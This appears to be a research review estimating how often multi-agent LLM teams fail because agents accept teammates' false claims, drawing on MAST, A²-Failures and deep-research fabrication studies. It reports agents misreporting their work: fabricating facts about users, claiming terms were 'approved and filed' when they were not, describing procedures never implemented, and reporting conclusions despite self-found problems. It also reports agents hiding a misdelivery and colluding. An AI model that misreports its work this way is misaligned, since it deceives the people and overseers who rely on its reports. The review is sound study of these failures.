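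An agent can fabricate information without intending to deceive. About a quarter of the failures that Wang and colleagues traced to their origins began with a fabrication, but mistakes that involve no fabrication can do as much damage. In the AgentRx data, misreading tool output was the critical failure about three times as often as inventing information.

Agents in a team constantly accept each other's claims without checking them, which does no harm when the claims are true. Dividing the work would have little point if every agent repeated what its teammates had done. Counting every unchecked claim as a failure would therefore overstate the number of failures. A count limited to fabrications would miss the honest mistakes that teammates also accept.

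### How MAST labels these events

None of MAST's 14 modes is specifically about an agent that accepts a teammate's false claim. MAST does have a mode for the opposite error, ignoring another agent's input (FM-2.5). Cemri and colleagues illustrate it with a problem about a painter who has finished five of 12 rooms and needs seven hours for each. One agent answered that the remaining rooms would take 14 hours. It then reviewed a teammate's solution and agreed that 49 hours was correct, but still gave 14 as its final answer.

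Several of the traces that Cemri and colleagues published contain at least part of the four-step sequence, but their labels describe something else. In the HyperAgent run on matplotlib's sliders, for example, the planner treated a test as passed although the executor's message described the output as only an example. Both labels for that run (FM-1.2 and FM-2.4) concern the navigator's unreported fix, not the planner's error.

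The planner may not have seen the executor's remark, because agents in HyperAgent do not pass on all their reasoning. The navigator's fix, for example, went unreported. If the planner did receive the remark, it ignored a plain warning, and the system needs a more careful planner. If it received only the output, it had a realistic test result and no sign that the result was made up. In that case, the system needs a harness that attaches the actual tool output to every report.

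In another HyperAgent run, the team had to fix a bug in Flask, a Python framework for websites. The editor reported that it had changed a function to accept a new parameter. The executor then ran a test, which failed because the function did not recognise the parameter, and concluded that the edit had not been made. Cemri and colleagues labelled the run as premature termination (FM-3.1). That label describes the unfinished work, but it would also fit a team that stopped early without making any false claims. The executor's test exposed the editor's false claim, and was the kind of check that the planner omitted in the matplotlib run.

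In the clearest example, the demonstration trace from MAST's annotation software, an agent accepts that 1 + 1 is 3. All four steps occur within three lines. The answer is a mistake rather than an invented observation, and the agent that accepted it could have checked it without tools.

The label for a missing check (FM-3.2) would fit this trace, but it also covers agents that fail to check their own work, as in the AG2 run where 20 fish was misread as $20. Premature consensus, the label from the debate studies, is closer to what happened here, but it describes agreement on an answer rather than reliance on a report of what a teammate did.

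*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system that learns the normal pattern of a team's runs and raises an alarm when a run departs from it. To place hallucination, or invented content, within MAST, the researchers had to divide it among four modes: conversation reset (FM-2.1), task derailment (FM-2.3), reasoning-action mismatch (FM-2.6) and loss of conversation history (FM-1.4).

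These four modes make up about a quarter of all MAST labels, but that share is a poor measure of hallucination. Solomon and colleagues link the same modes to other causes, such as instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or in an agent's memory. The modes also describe what happens to the conversation or the task after a hallucination, not whether another agent accepted it. Solomon and colleagues' system doesn't explicitly model MAST's verification failures, so it would detect a missing check only indirectly, for example through an unusually short run.

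### Invented claims about users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single coordinator that serves every user with teams in which each user has a separate agent. It covers 77 scenarios in four settings but directly counts invented claims in only one, where personal assistants arrange a shared meal or trip for 4, 8 or 16 people.

In each of that setting's 25 scenarios, one person has a request, and an episode succeeds if the final order or booking meets it. In one scenario, four colleagues order dinner under a $92 limit. Darius has coeliac disease and has left a note asking the team not to buy the certified gluten-free option for him. Only his agent can read the note, so that agent must tell the others about it before Elena's agent, which controls the checkout, places the order.

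The researchers defined a fabrication as a claim about a user's preferences, health, history or similar matters that an agent states as fact without any support in the information available to it. If Wen's agent told the group that Darius was happy to share a main course, and nothing in its notes or messages suggested this, the claim would count. They identified such claims in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 read the transcripts of an episode and listed suspected fabrications with exact quotations.
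2. Software confirmed that each quotation appeared in the records.
3. Claude Opus 5 received each claim again, searched the speaker's information for anything that might support it, and rejected the accusation if in doubt.

A claim counted only if the speaker was the first to make it, so repeating a teammate's made-up claim did not add to the total. The table gives the results for the two Claude models. The researchers didn't run the judge on the GPT teams.

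| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Team episodes judged | 2,415 | 2,374 |
| At least one fabrication | 57.6% | 53.3% |
| At least one fabrication before checkout | 41.3% | 39.1% |
| Teams honoured the request | 44% | 37% |
| A single coordinator honoured the request | 88% | 75% |

The figures for claims made before checkout matter more, because a claim made after the order was final could not have affected it. These figures are still shares of episodes, though, and an episode with 16 agents has many more chances for a fabrication than one with four. The judge also examined text other than messages to teammates, so some claims may never have reached another agent.

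Paliskara and colleagues did not validate the judge, Opus 5, against human readers, and it judged transcripts from its own model as well as from Sonnet 5. The judge was instructed to avoid doubtful accusations, which makes an overcount less likely. The definition covers only statements about people, so an agent's false report that it had checked a price would not count.

The study's other findings suggest that the teams did poorly mainly because true messages arrived too late. Someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of completed team episodes, but the request was in that agent's input at checkout in only 47–67%. The study does not show that fabrications caused the poor results, as the paper acknowledges.

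To test this, the researchers reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its waiting messages. This rescued 73.1% of the Opus 5 episodes and 62.3% of the Sonnet 5 episodes, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% for plain reruns. A separate experiment gave the agents house rules, such as not changing another person's order without asking that person's agent. Teams then honoured the request much more often, in 58% (Opus 5) and 61% (Sonnet 5) of episodes, but the share of episodes with a fabrication hardly changed, at 57.3% and 55.7%.

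### An audit of ten declared fixes

Agents also make false claims about their own work. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) audited such claims on AITRAP, a live platform where 19 agents work on a shared collection of problems. A privileged account there announces software repairs. In 179 announcements, Lei and Lei found ten claims that someone had changed the code in a particular file. They then searched each file for the claimed change, such as a check on incoming data.

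Four of the ten claims (40%) failed this search. With so few claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. Lei and Lei point out that the ten are all the code-level claims in their records, not a sample, but 40% is still not a reliable estimate for any other system.

The four failures are also less serious than they sound, because the audit did not establish that any of the fixes was missing:

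- In two cases, the change was in a different file from the one in the announcement.
- In one, it was in a file with the right name, but in a directory outside the search.
- In the last, the researchers could not reproduce their own negative result. The relevant setting was in the named file after all.

A second check failed three claims because their files were last modified before the announcement. This is a poor test, since developers normally make a fix before announcing it. The researchers also ran the platform, and one of them operated the account that made the announcements, so it isn't clear how far these were an agent's own claims. The audit does not show that any other agent relied on them. Its modest practical lesson is that an announcement can give the wrong location for a real fix, and that a simple search can catch this.

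### Agents with private information

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents check what their teammates tell them, using more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Each agent works for a different principal, the person or organisation it represents. It has its own documents, tools and passwords in an isolated container, and can reach the other agents only by sending messages. The agents ran in three commercial harnesses: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, Codex with two versions of GPT-5.6, and Cursor with Grok 4.6.

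The principals share a goal in 374 of the scenarios. In most of these, a lead agent prepares a legal document, and other agents hold some of the sources for it. Another 56 scenarios combine a shared task with conflicting interests, such as a security investigation in which one agent has private orders to cover up the cause. The remaining 58, which include sales and contract negotiations, are competitive.

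The researchers recorded what happened in each container, whether the final product was correct and how each agent behaved towards the others. With the container logs, they could compare an agent's statement that it had no access to a file with what it could in fact reach. Software first tagged events such as unanswered requests. The researchers then developed categories through open coding, as in MAST, and checked the most important tags against the logs. The result is a taxonomy called A²-Failures, with 20 modes in four categories:

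| Category | Modes |
|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | An agent never contacts a listed peer that has needed material; contacts a peer only if the task says what it holds; does not realise that it has a capability; fails to use a peer's reply; changes the limits of a task when passing it on |
| Grounding and consistency | An agent asks a peer to analyse material the peer does not have; finishes before a peer replies; declares a document unavailable without asking the peer that holds it; files a record that conflicts with the other party's; leaves a record that nobody can trace to its authorisation |
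| Verification | An agent never goes back to the source of a peer's claim; treats a peer's report of evidence as the evidence; notices a contradiction but does not act on it; has all the facts behind a contradiction but does not draw the conclusion |
| Conduct and fidelity | An agent claims an action it did not take; reveals private information; follows a private instruction despite contrary evidence; colludes with others; looks for a forbidden route to its goal; acts on an approval or rule outside its period of validity |

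False claims can arise in several of these categories. In one run, the lead agent on an antitrust case wrote that an expert's report had not been provided. Another agent had the report, but the lead had contacted none of the three agents on its list. In another run, an agent had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup. After its browsing tool blocked two requests, it told its team that it had no web access, and the team failed the task. A different agent in the same position found the answer with an ordinary command-line request, so the first agent's claim was an honest mistake about its own abilities.

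Other claims were closer to fabrication. In a contract negotiation, a specialist agent reported that terms were "approved and filed", but its lead found no approval record in the designated place.

### Whether agents went back to the source

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent refetched a document or repeated a query to check a peer's factual claim. Agents did sometimes redo calculations. In one negotiation, a buyer's agent recalculated the contract figures instead of copying the seller's.

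The paper also claims more broadly that agents do no verification on their own initiative, but its own examples contradict this. In one, a security agent asked a release agent whether a program depended on a malicious package. The release agent withheld the full list of dependencies, and the security agent voted to block the release because it could not rule the package out. The release agent shipped the program anyway, but the security agent had not accepted an unsupported claim. In another run, an agent presented text generated by a search tool as exact quotations from FIFA, the football federation, and withdrew the claim after a teammate objected.

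The narrower finding, that no agent went back to the source, is more convincing, but it partly reflects the experiment's design. An agent often could not fetch the source because only its peer had the document or the internet connection, though it could still have asked for the original record or questioned a second peer. Some runs contained no claims from peers. For example, Codex agents that led legal tasks sent no messages in 46 runs. No rate can be calculated from this finding without a count of the times an agent could have gone back to a source.

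The researchers also relied on language-model agents for tagging. People checked the tags as far as they could, but the researchers warn that the tagging may have missed failures. It may also have missed a few successful checks, and even one would disprove a claim that none occurred. They say their results cover which failures occur, not how often, and that the effects of the harness and the model are hard to separate because each harness ran its own models.

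### Four kinds of verification failure

The verification category of A²-Failures covers more than the acceptance of false claims. The table gives an example of each mode and the MAST mode that Shekkizhar and colleagues consider nearest to it.

| Mode | Example | Nearest MAST mode |
|---|---|---|
| No re-check (V1) | Two agents agree that their team has no internet access | FM-3.2 No or incomplete verification |
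| Filing on unchecked corroboration (V2) | A coordinator reports a World Cup result based on quotations from its teammates | FM-3.2 No or incomplete verification |
| Detection without consequence (V3) | An escrow service notices conflicting tracking numbers but does not refund the buyer | FM-3.3 Incorrect verification |
| Undrawn conclusion (V4) | A seller's agent raises a price without working out that the customer could end up $1,900 worse off | FM-2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch |

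The claims in the first two examples were true. Nobody on the first team had internet access, and in the second example, the coordinator's teammates had quoted real reports from several news sources. The coordinator noted "four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" and submitted the right answer without opening any of the reports. Accepting a claim unchecked does harm when the claim is false. If the only agent with web access wrongly says it has none, its teammates may conclude that the question can't be answered and stop trying.

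The escrow run contains all four steps of a harmful acceptance. A buyer paid $428, but the parcel went to the wrong address. The seller's agent, which had instructions to hide the misdelivery, gave the escrow agent a different tracking number and said the parcel's postcode matched the order. The escrow agent noticed that the two tracking numbers differed and refused to pay the seller. But it accepted the statement about the postcode, which meant the conditions for a refund were not met, so it held the money. The seller's own filed record contained a different postcode from the order.

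The escrow agent therefore did some checking. It compared two claims in front of it, but failed on the one that required looking at the underlying record. A rule requiring sellers to submit the shipping label itself would have removed the need to trust a description of it.

In a similar run, an agent wanted to buy eight tents. The merchant's agent said that only two were left and that more would take 18 days to arrive, although 40 were in the warehouse. The buyer's agent saw on a public shipping board that a carton of the tents was about to leave the same warehouse. It pointed out the contradiction and asked for the stock figures, but the merchant's agent refused to give them, and the buyer's agent gave up. Shekkizhar and colleagues count this as a failure to act on the contradiction, since a purchase was possible. But the merchant's agent had also refused to promise delivery on time, so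 it isn't obvious what a more suspicious buyer could have achieved.

In one security run, a false claim persisted even after a teammate had rejected it. An analyst's logs showed that an attack came from one computer, but the lead had isolated another and refused to change this. The analyst named the right computer in its written account but entered the lead's choice in the field for the isolated host. The field may only have recorded what the lead had done, but a reader who relied on it would still have mistaken the wrong computer for the source of the attack.

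An agent can fail to draw a conclusion without anyone having made a false claim. The seller's agent in the table estimated that a package was worth between $6,550 and $10,350 more to the customer, and it raised the price by $8,450. It could have seen the possible loss by subtracting one of its own numbers from another. The researchers did not publish the number of verification failures in A²-Failures, but that number would overstate how often agents accept false claims because it would include cases like this one.

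Like MAST, A²-Failures divides the event into two failures. Claiming an action that did not happen falls under conduct, and failing to check the claim falls under verification. An annotator can apply both labels to one run, but no single code links the false claim to the teammate that relied on it.

### Checks that the procedure requires

The same models checked carefully when checking was part of their job. In one scenario, a trainer agent submitted a machine-learning model, and a release agent had to compare the model's outputs with reference values before approving it. The release agent rejected the first submission because one value was off by 13.77. It offered to test a corrected version on new values so that the trainer could not prepare for the old ones. It approved the model only after two later rounds showed no difference.

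In another scenario, an engineer agent needed a signed approval from a governance agent before it could release a data build. The engineer agent could have written the approval file itself but refused, reasoning that approving its own build would be worthless.

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a system is only as reliable as its least reliable participant unless its rules require a check. The release and governance runs support the part about rules, though they are individual examples without a comparison group. They also suggest that the agents that skipped checks elsewhere were able to make them. The release agent had a defined test, access to the submitted model and the authority to reject it. The escrow agent could decide but had only the seller's word for the postcode. The security agent that voted against the malicious package had good reasons but could not stop the release.

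## What share of failures comes from accepted false claims

None of the failure studies measures how often a team fails because one agent accepted a teammate's false claim. To measure this, researchers would have to correct each accepted false claim and rerun the team to see whether it then succeeded. The published data do allow rough estimates. Unless stated otherwise, the estimates below are this report's own calculations from the studies' counts.

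### MAST's verification labels

Two MAST failure modes, no or incomplete verification (8.2%) and incorrect verification (9.1%), make up 17.3% of the labels that Cemri and colleagues published. The share of failures that come from accepted false claims could be higher or lower than this.

This estimate may be too high because the two modes also cover agents that failed to check their own work, like the AG2 assistant that took 20 fish to mean $20. It may be too low because annotators can label an invented result as another mode. Of the 25 runs that Wang and colleagues traced to a fabrication, 15 were labeled as reasoning-action mismatch and 15 as disobeyed task specification.

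The 17.3% is also a share of labels, not of failures. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues labelled, the two verification modes make up about 32% of the labels. But each mode appeared in 44 runs, so between 44 and 88 runs (46% to 93%) had at least one of them. The range is wide because the paper doesn't report how many runs had both.

About a third of these verification labels (30 of 88) belong to runs that began with a fabrication. If the same proportion held for MAST's own data, such labels would make up about 6% of the total. The 6% figure is a rough guess because nearly all the fabrications come from one system, CaptainAgent.

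### Runs that began with a fabrication

The origin data are more useful because they count each failed run once. Of the 95 runs, 25 (26%) began with a fabrication. Of these 25, 16 carried the label for incorrect verification and 14 the label for no or incomplete verification. If *n* is the number that carried at least one of the two labels, then

16 ≤ *n* ≤ 25.

Between 17% and 26% of the failures combined an initial fabrication with a missing or faulty check. The minimum applies if all 14 runs are among the 16, and the maximum if every run has at least one of the two labels. The true figure may be nearer 26%, because a single check usually gets only one of the two labels.

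With only 95 runs, chance matters too. The 95% Wilson interval, a margin of error that works well for small samples, is 11–26% for 16 of the 95 runs and 19–36% for 25 of them. These intervals do not account for labelling errors. If a human reviewer moved five of the 25 fabrications to another category, the higher estimate would fall from 25 of 95 runs (26%) to 20 (21%).

The range includes some runs that it shouldn't. In the run with the placeholder Google Maps key, for example, a tool rather than a teammate accepted the invention. The labels also don't show who relied on a fabrication, so the same agent may have invented a fact, failed to check it and put it in the final answer.

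The range also leaves out honest mistakes. In ten runs, the failure began when an agent misread or dropped an observation, and eight to ten of these also had a verification label. Adding them gives 24 to 35 runs, or 25% to 37% of the failures.

The count also omits fabrications that came after an earlier fault. It would exclude the bill-splitting run, because the tester invented its report after the coder made the rounding error. In 26 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault other than a harness fault contributed to the failure. Some of these may have been fabrications, but the paper does not break them down by kind.

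A much broader count would include every run in which the team kept an error and reused it, which Wang and colleagues found in 74 runs (78%). Typically, an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, and the team then acted on it. But the 74 runs also include bad plans and errors that an agent reused without passing them on, so the figure is far too broad to estimate accepted false claims.

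### How the system and the definition change the answer

The table shows how the share and its interval change with the system and the definition:

| What counts | Runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, Magentic-One only | 2 of 29 | 7% | 2–22% |
| Fabrication, CaptainAgent only | 23 of 59 | 39% | 28–52% |
| Fabrication, all systems | 25 of 95 | 26% | 19–36% |
| Fabrication with incorrect verification, all systems | 16 of 95 | 17% | 11–26% |
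| Fabrication or faulty coordination, all systems | 33 of 95 | 35% | 26–45% |

The intervals for Magentic-One and CaptainAgent do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The overall share would be 23% if the two systems were weighted equally and 29% if they were weighted by their numbers in the full Who&When benchmark, but neither figure can be used to predict the share for a third system.

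The last row adds the eight runs that began with a faulty handoff between agents. When CaptainAgent's manager passed on the wrong task, its experts accepted a false account of what the user wanted. Whether that counts as accepting a false claim is partly a matter of definition, because the experts could not compare the task with the user's question.

The human annotations by Barke and colleagues suggest a lower figure. Excluding the single-agent runs from τ-bench, invention of new information was the critical failure in 16 of 131 runs (12%, interval 8–19%). This category also covers omissions, so the share for invented claims alone could be lower still.

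Barke and colleagues also describe a Magentic-One run in which the orchestrator switched from the web browser agent to the file reader and recovered from the error marked as decisive in Who&When. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. An annotator who stopped at the first visible mistake would have missed the invented path.

### Unverifiable claims in CooperBench

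Khatua and colleagues labeled the symptoms of failures in pairs of coding agents. Unverifiable claims account for 4.3% of the labels and broken commitments for 3.7%. Their combined share, 8.0%, is well below the 17–26% from the origin data.

The two results need not agree, because an unverifiable claim can be true and a fabrication can be easy to check. The 8.0% is a share of symptom labels, while the origin data classify each run by its first error. The tasks also differ. The CooperBench agents changed code in separate copies of a program, while most of the runs in the origin data involved answering questions.

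Even within CooperBench, the estimated share depends heavily on the method. The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and identified broken promises as the underlying cause in 16 of them (32%, interval 21–46%). In one run, an agent falsely reported adding a check, and its partner trusted the report and built on it. Not every broken promise has this effect, so 32% probably overestimates the share of failures that come from accepted false claims.

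In another 21 of the 50 runs, agents made the opposite mistake and disregarded what their partners had clearly told them. Making agents more suspicious of each other could prevent some failures caused by broken promises, but it could also cause more failures of this kind. A better remedy would be for agents to give their partners evidence, such as the changed lines of code, so that the partners can tell true claims from false ones.

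### Fabrication by research agents

Researchers have also counted fabrications by deep-research agents, which search for information over many steps and write a report. These studies mostly treat the system as a single agent, so they show how often agents fabricate claims but not how often other agents accept them.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 modes. The most common, at 18.95%, was "strategic content fabrication", which covers professional-sounding terms, methods or references without factual support. Failure to verify important or conflicting information accounted for another 8.72%. The word "strategic" suggests intent to deceive, which can't be determined from a finished report.

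The language models that proposed these categories started from examples drawn partly from MAST, which has no mode for invented content. The new taxonomy adds one, which is its largest. The exact size of this mode is uncertain because agreement between human experts and the automatic annotator was published only for three broad categories, not for fabrication separately.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied 800 runs in which a single agent carried out a research project, from the first idea to the written report. The tasks came from published papers whose findings were withheld. A judging agent compared each report with the code, data and logs behind it, and assigned 12,712 labels in total from a list of 45 failure patterns.

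On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, this judge reached a kappa of 0.75 for individual patterns, compared with 0.53 for a language model that saw only the transcript. Access to the files matters because an invented result can look normal in the report.

Invented evidence, such as false citations or numbers from experiments that never took place, makes up about 5% of all labels. But 72.1% of runs had a report describing a procedure the code did not implement, and 60.5% had a claim that nothing in the run supported. Fei and colleagues put these in a separate group of unsupported claims, although they describe them as reports of work the agent did not do. If fabrication includes any such report, it occurred in at least 72% of runs, so the share depends on both the definition of fabrication and whether labels or runs are counted.

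The narrower count also depends on the model. Invented sources appeared in 13% of runs with GLM-5.2 and 61% with GPT-5-mini. Invented results appeared in 3% of runs with Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5 and 36% with Qwen3.7-Max. But unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems, so a stronger model may invent fewer sources and results yet still describe work it did not do.

### Checking, false claims and failed runs

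Readers can easily confuse how often agents check each other's claims, how often those claims are false, and how often a false claim determines the outcome.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent that went back to a source to check a claim, but some of the claims agents accepted were true. Checking doesn't always help, either. In 82.5% of the runs Fei and colleagues analysed, the agent found a serious problem in its own work during self-review and then reported the same conclusion anyway.

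In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) broke the work of six deep-research agents into individual claims and compared them with the retrieved sources. Between 10% and 15% of the claims had no support in any retrieved source. The researchers call these fabrications, but some may be true and come from the model's training. The researchers chose 100 questions that were especially likely to cause such errors, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

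The automatic checker correctly judged 95.2% of claims on one standard test and 87.3% on another, so its mistakes could account for a noticeable part of a 10–15% fabrication rate.

Zhan and colleagues separately counted planned actions that an agent based on its own earlier unsupported claims. These made up only 0.2% to 1.8% of actions in the five systems whose planning they could observe. The count leaves out later claims that repeat an earlier one, so it understates how far false information spreads. Although such actions were rare, a fabrication in an intermediate summary was often the earliest error behind a wrong answer on questions with a definite answer.

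A simple model shows how the three quantities fit together. Suppose a team relies on *n* claims, each of which is false with probability *f*. Its agents accept a false claim unchecked with probability *u*, and an accepted false claim ruins the run with probability *d*. If the claims are independent, the chance that at least one of them ruins the run is

1 − (1 − *fud*)ⁿ.

For example, let *n* = 50 and *f* = 0.12, and suppose agents never check anything, so *u* = 1. If one accepted false claim in 100 ruins its run, such claims ruin about 6% of runs. If one in 20 does, they ruin about 26%. Even exact figures for checking and false claims would not be enough to determine the answer, because it also depends on *d*, which none of these studies measures. These percentages are shares of all runs, and the share of failures would also depend on how many runs fail for other reasons.

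The closest available answer is 17–26%, but this range applies mainly to CaptainAgent and Magentic-One. Data from Barke and colleagues suggest that a share closer to 10% is plausible for other mixes of systems. The table gives the main estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets where each run counts once. The researchers themselves reported the 32%, 19% and 10–15% figures. The other estimates and all the intervals are calculations from their data.

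| Source | Estimate | Denominator | What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 17.3% | All labels on 1,642 traces | Missing, incomplete or incorrect verification | Includes agents that failed to check their own work |
| Wang and colleagues | 17–26% (11–36%) | 95 failed runs | First error was a fabrication, and the run has a verification label | Does not show that a teammate relied on the fabrication |
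| Wang and colleagues | 25–37% (18–47%) | 95 failed runs | As above, but also counting misread observations | Leaves out false claims made after the first error |
| Wang and colleagues | 35% (26–45%) | 95 failed runs | First error was a fabrication or a faulty handoff | Some handoffs may not involve a false claim |
| Barke and colleagues | 12% (8–19%) | 131 failed runs by teams | Invented information was the critical failure | Also counts omitted information |
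| Khatua and colleagues | 8.0% | Symptom labels on failed pairs | Unverifiable claims and broken commitments | The unverifiable claims may be true |
| Khatua and colleagues | 32% (21–46%) | 50 failed runs read by hand | An agent did not do what it had promised | The partner may not have relied on the promise |
| *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* | 19% | Failure labels on about 1,000 reports | Professional-sounding content without factual support | Does not measure reliance by teammates |
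| Fei and colleagues | 5% | 12,712 failure labels | Invented sources, citations and results | Covers single agents and leaves out other reports of work not done |
| Zhan and colleagues | 10–15% | Individual claims by six systems | Claims without support in the retrieved sources | Uses questions chosen to provoke errors, and some claims may be true |
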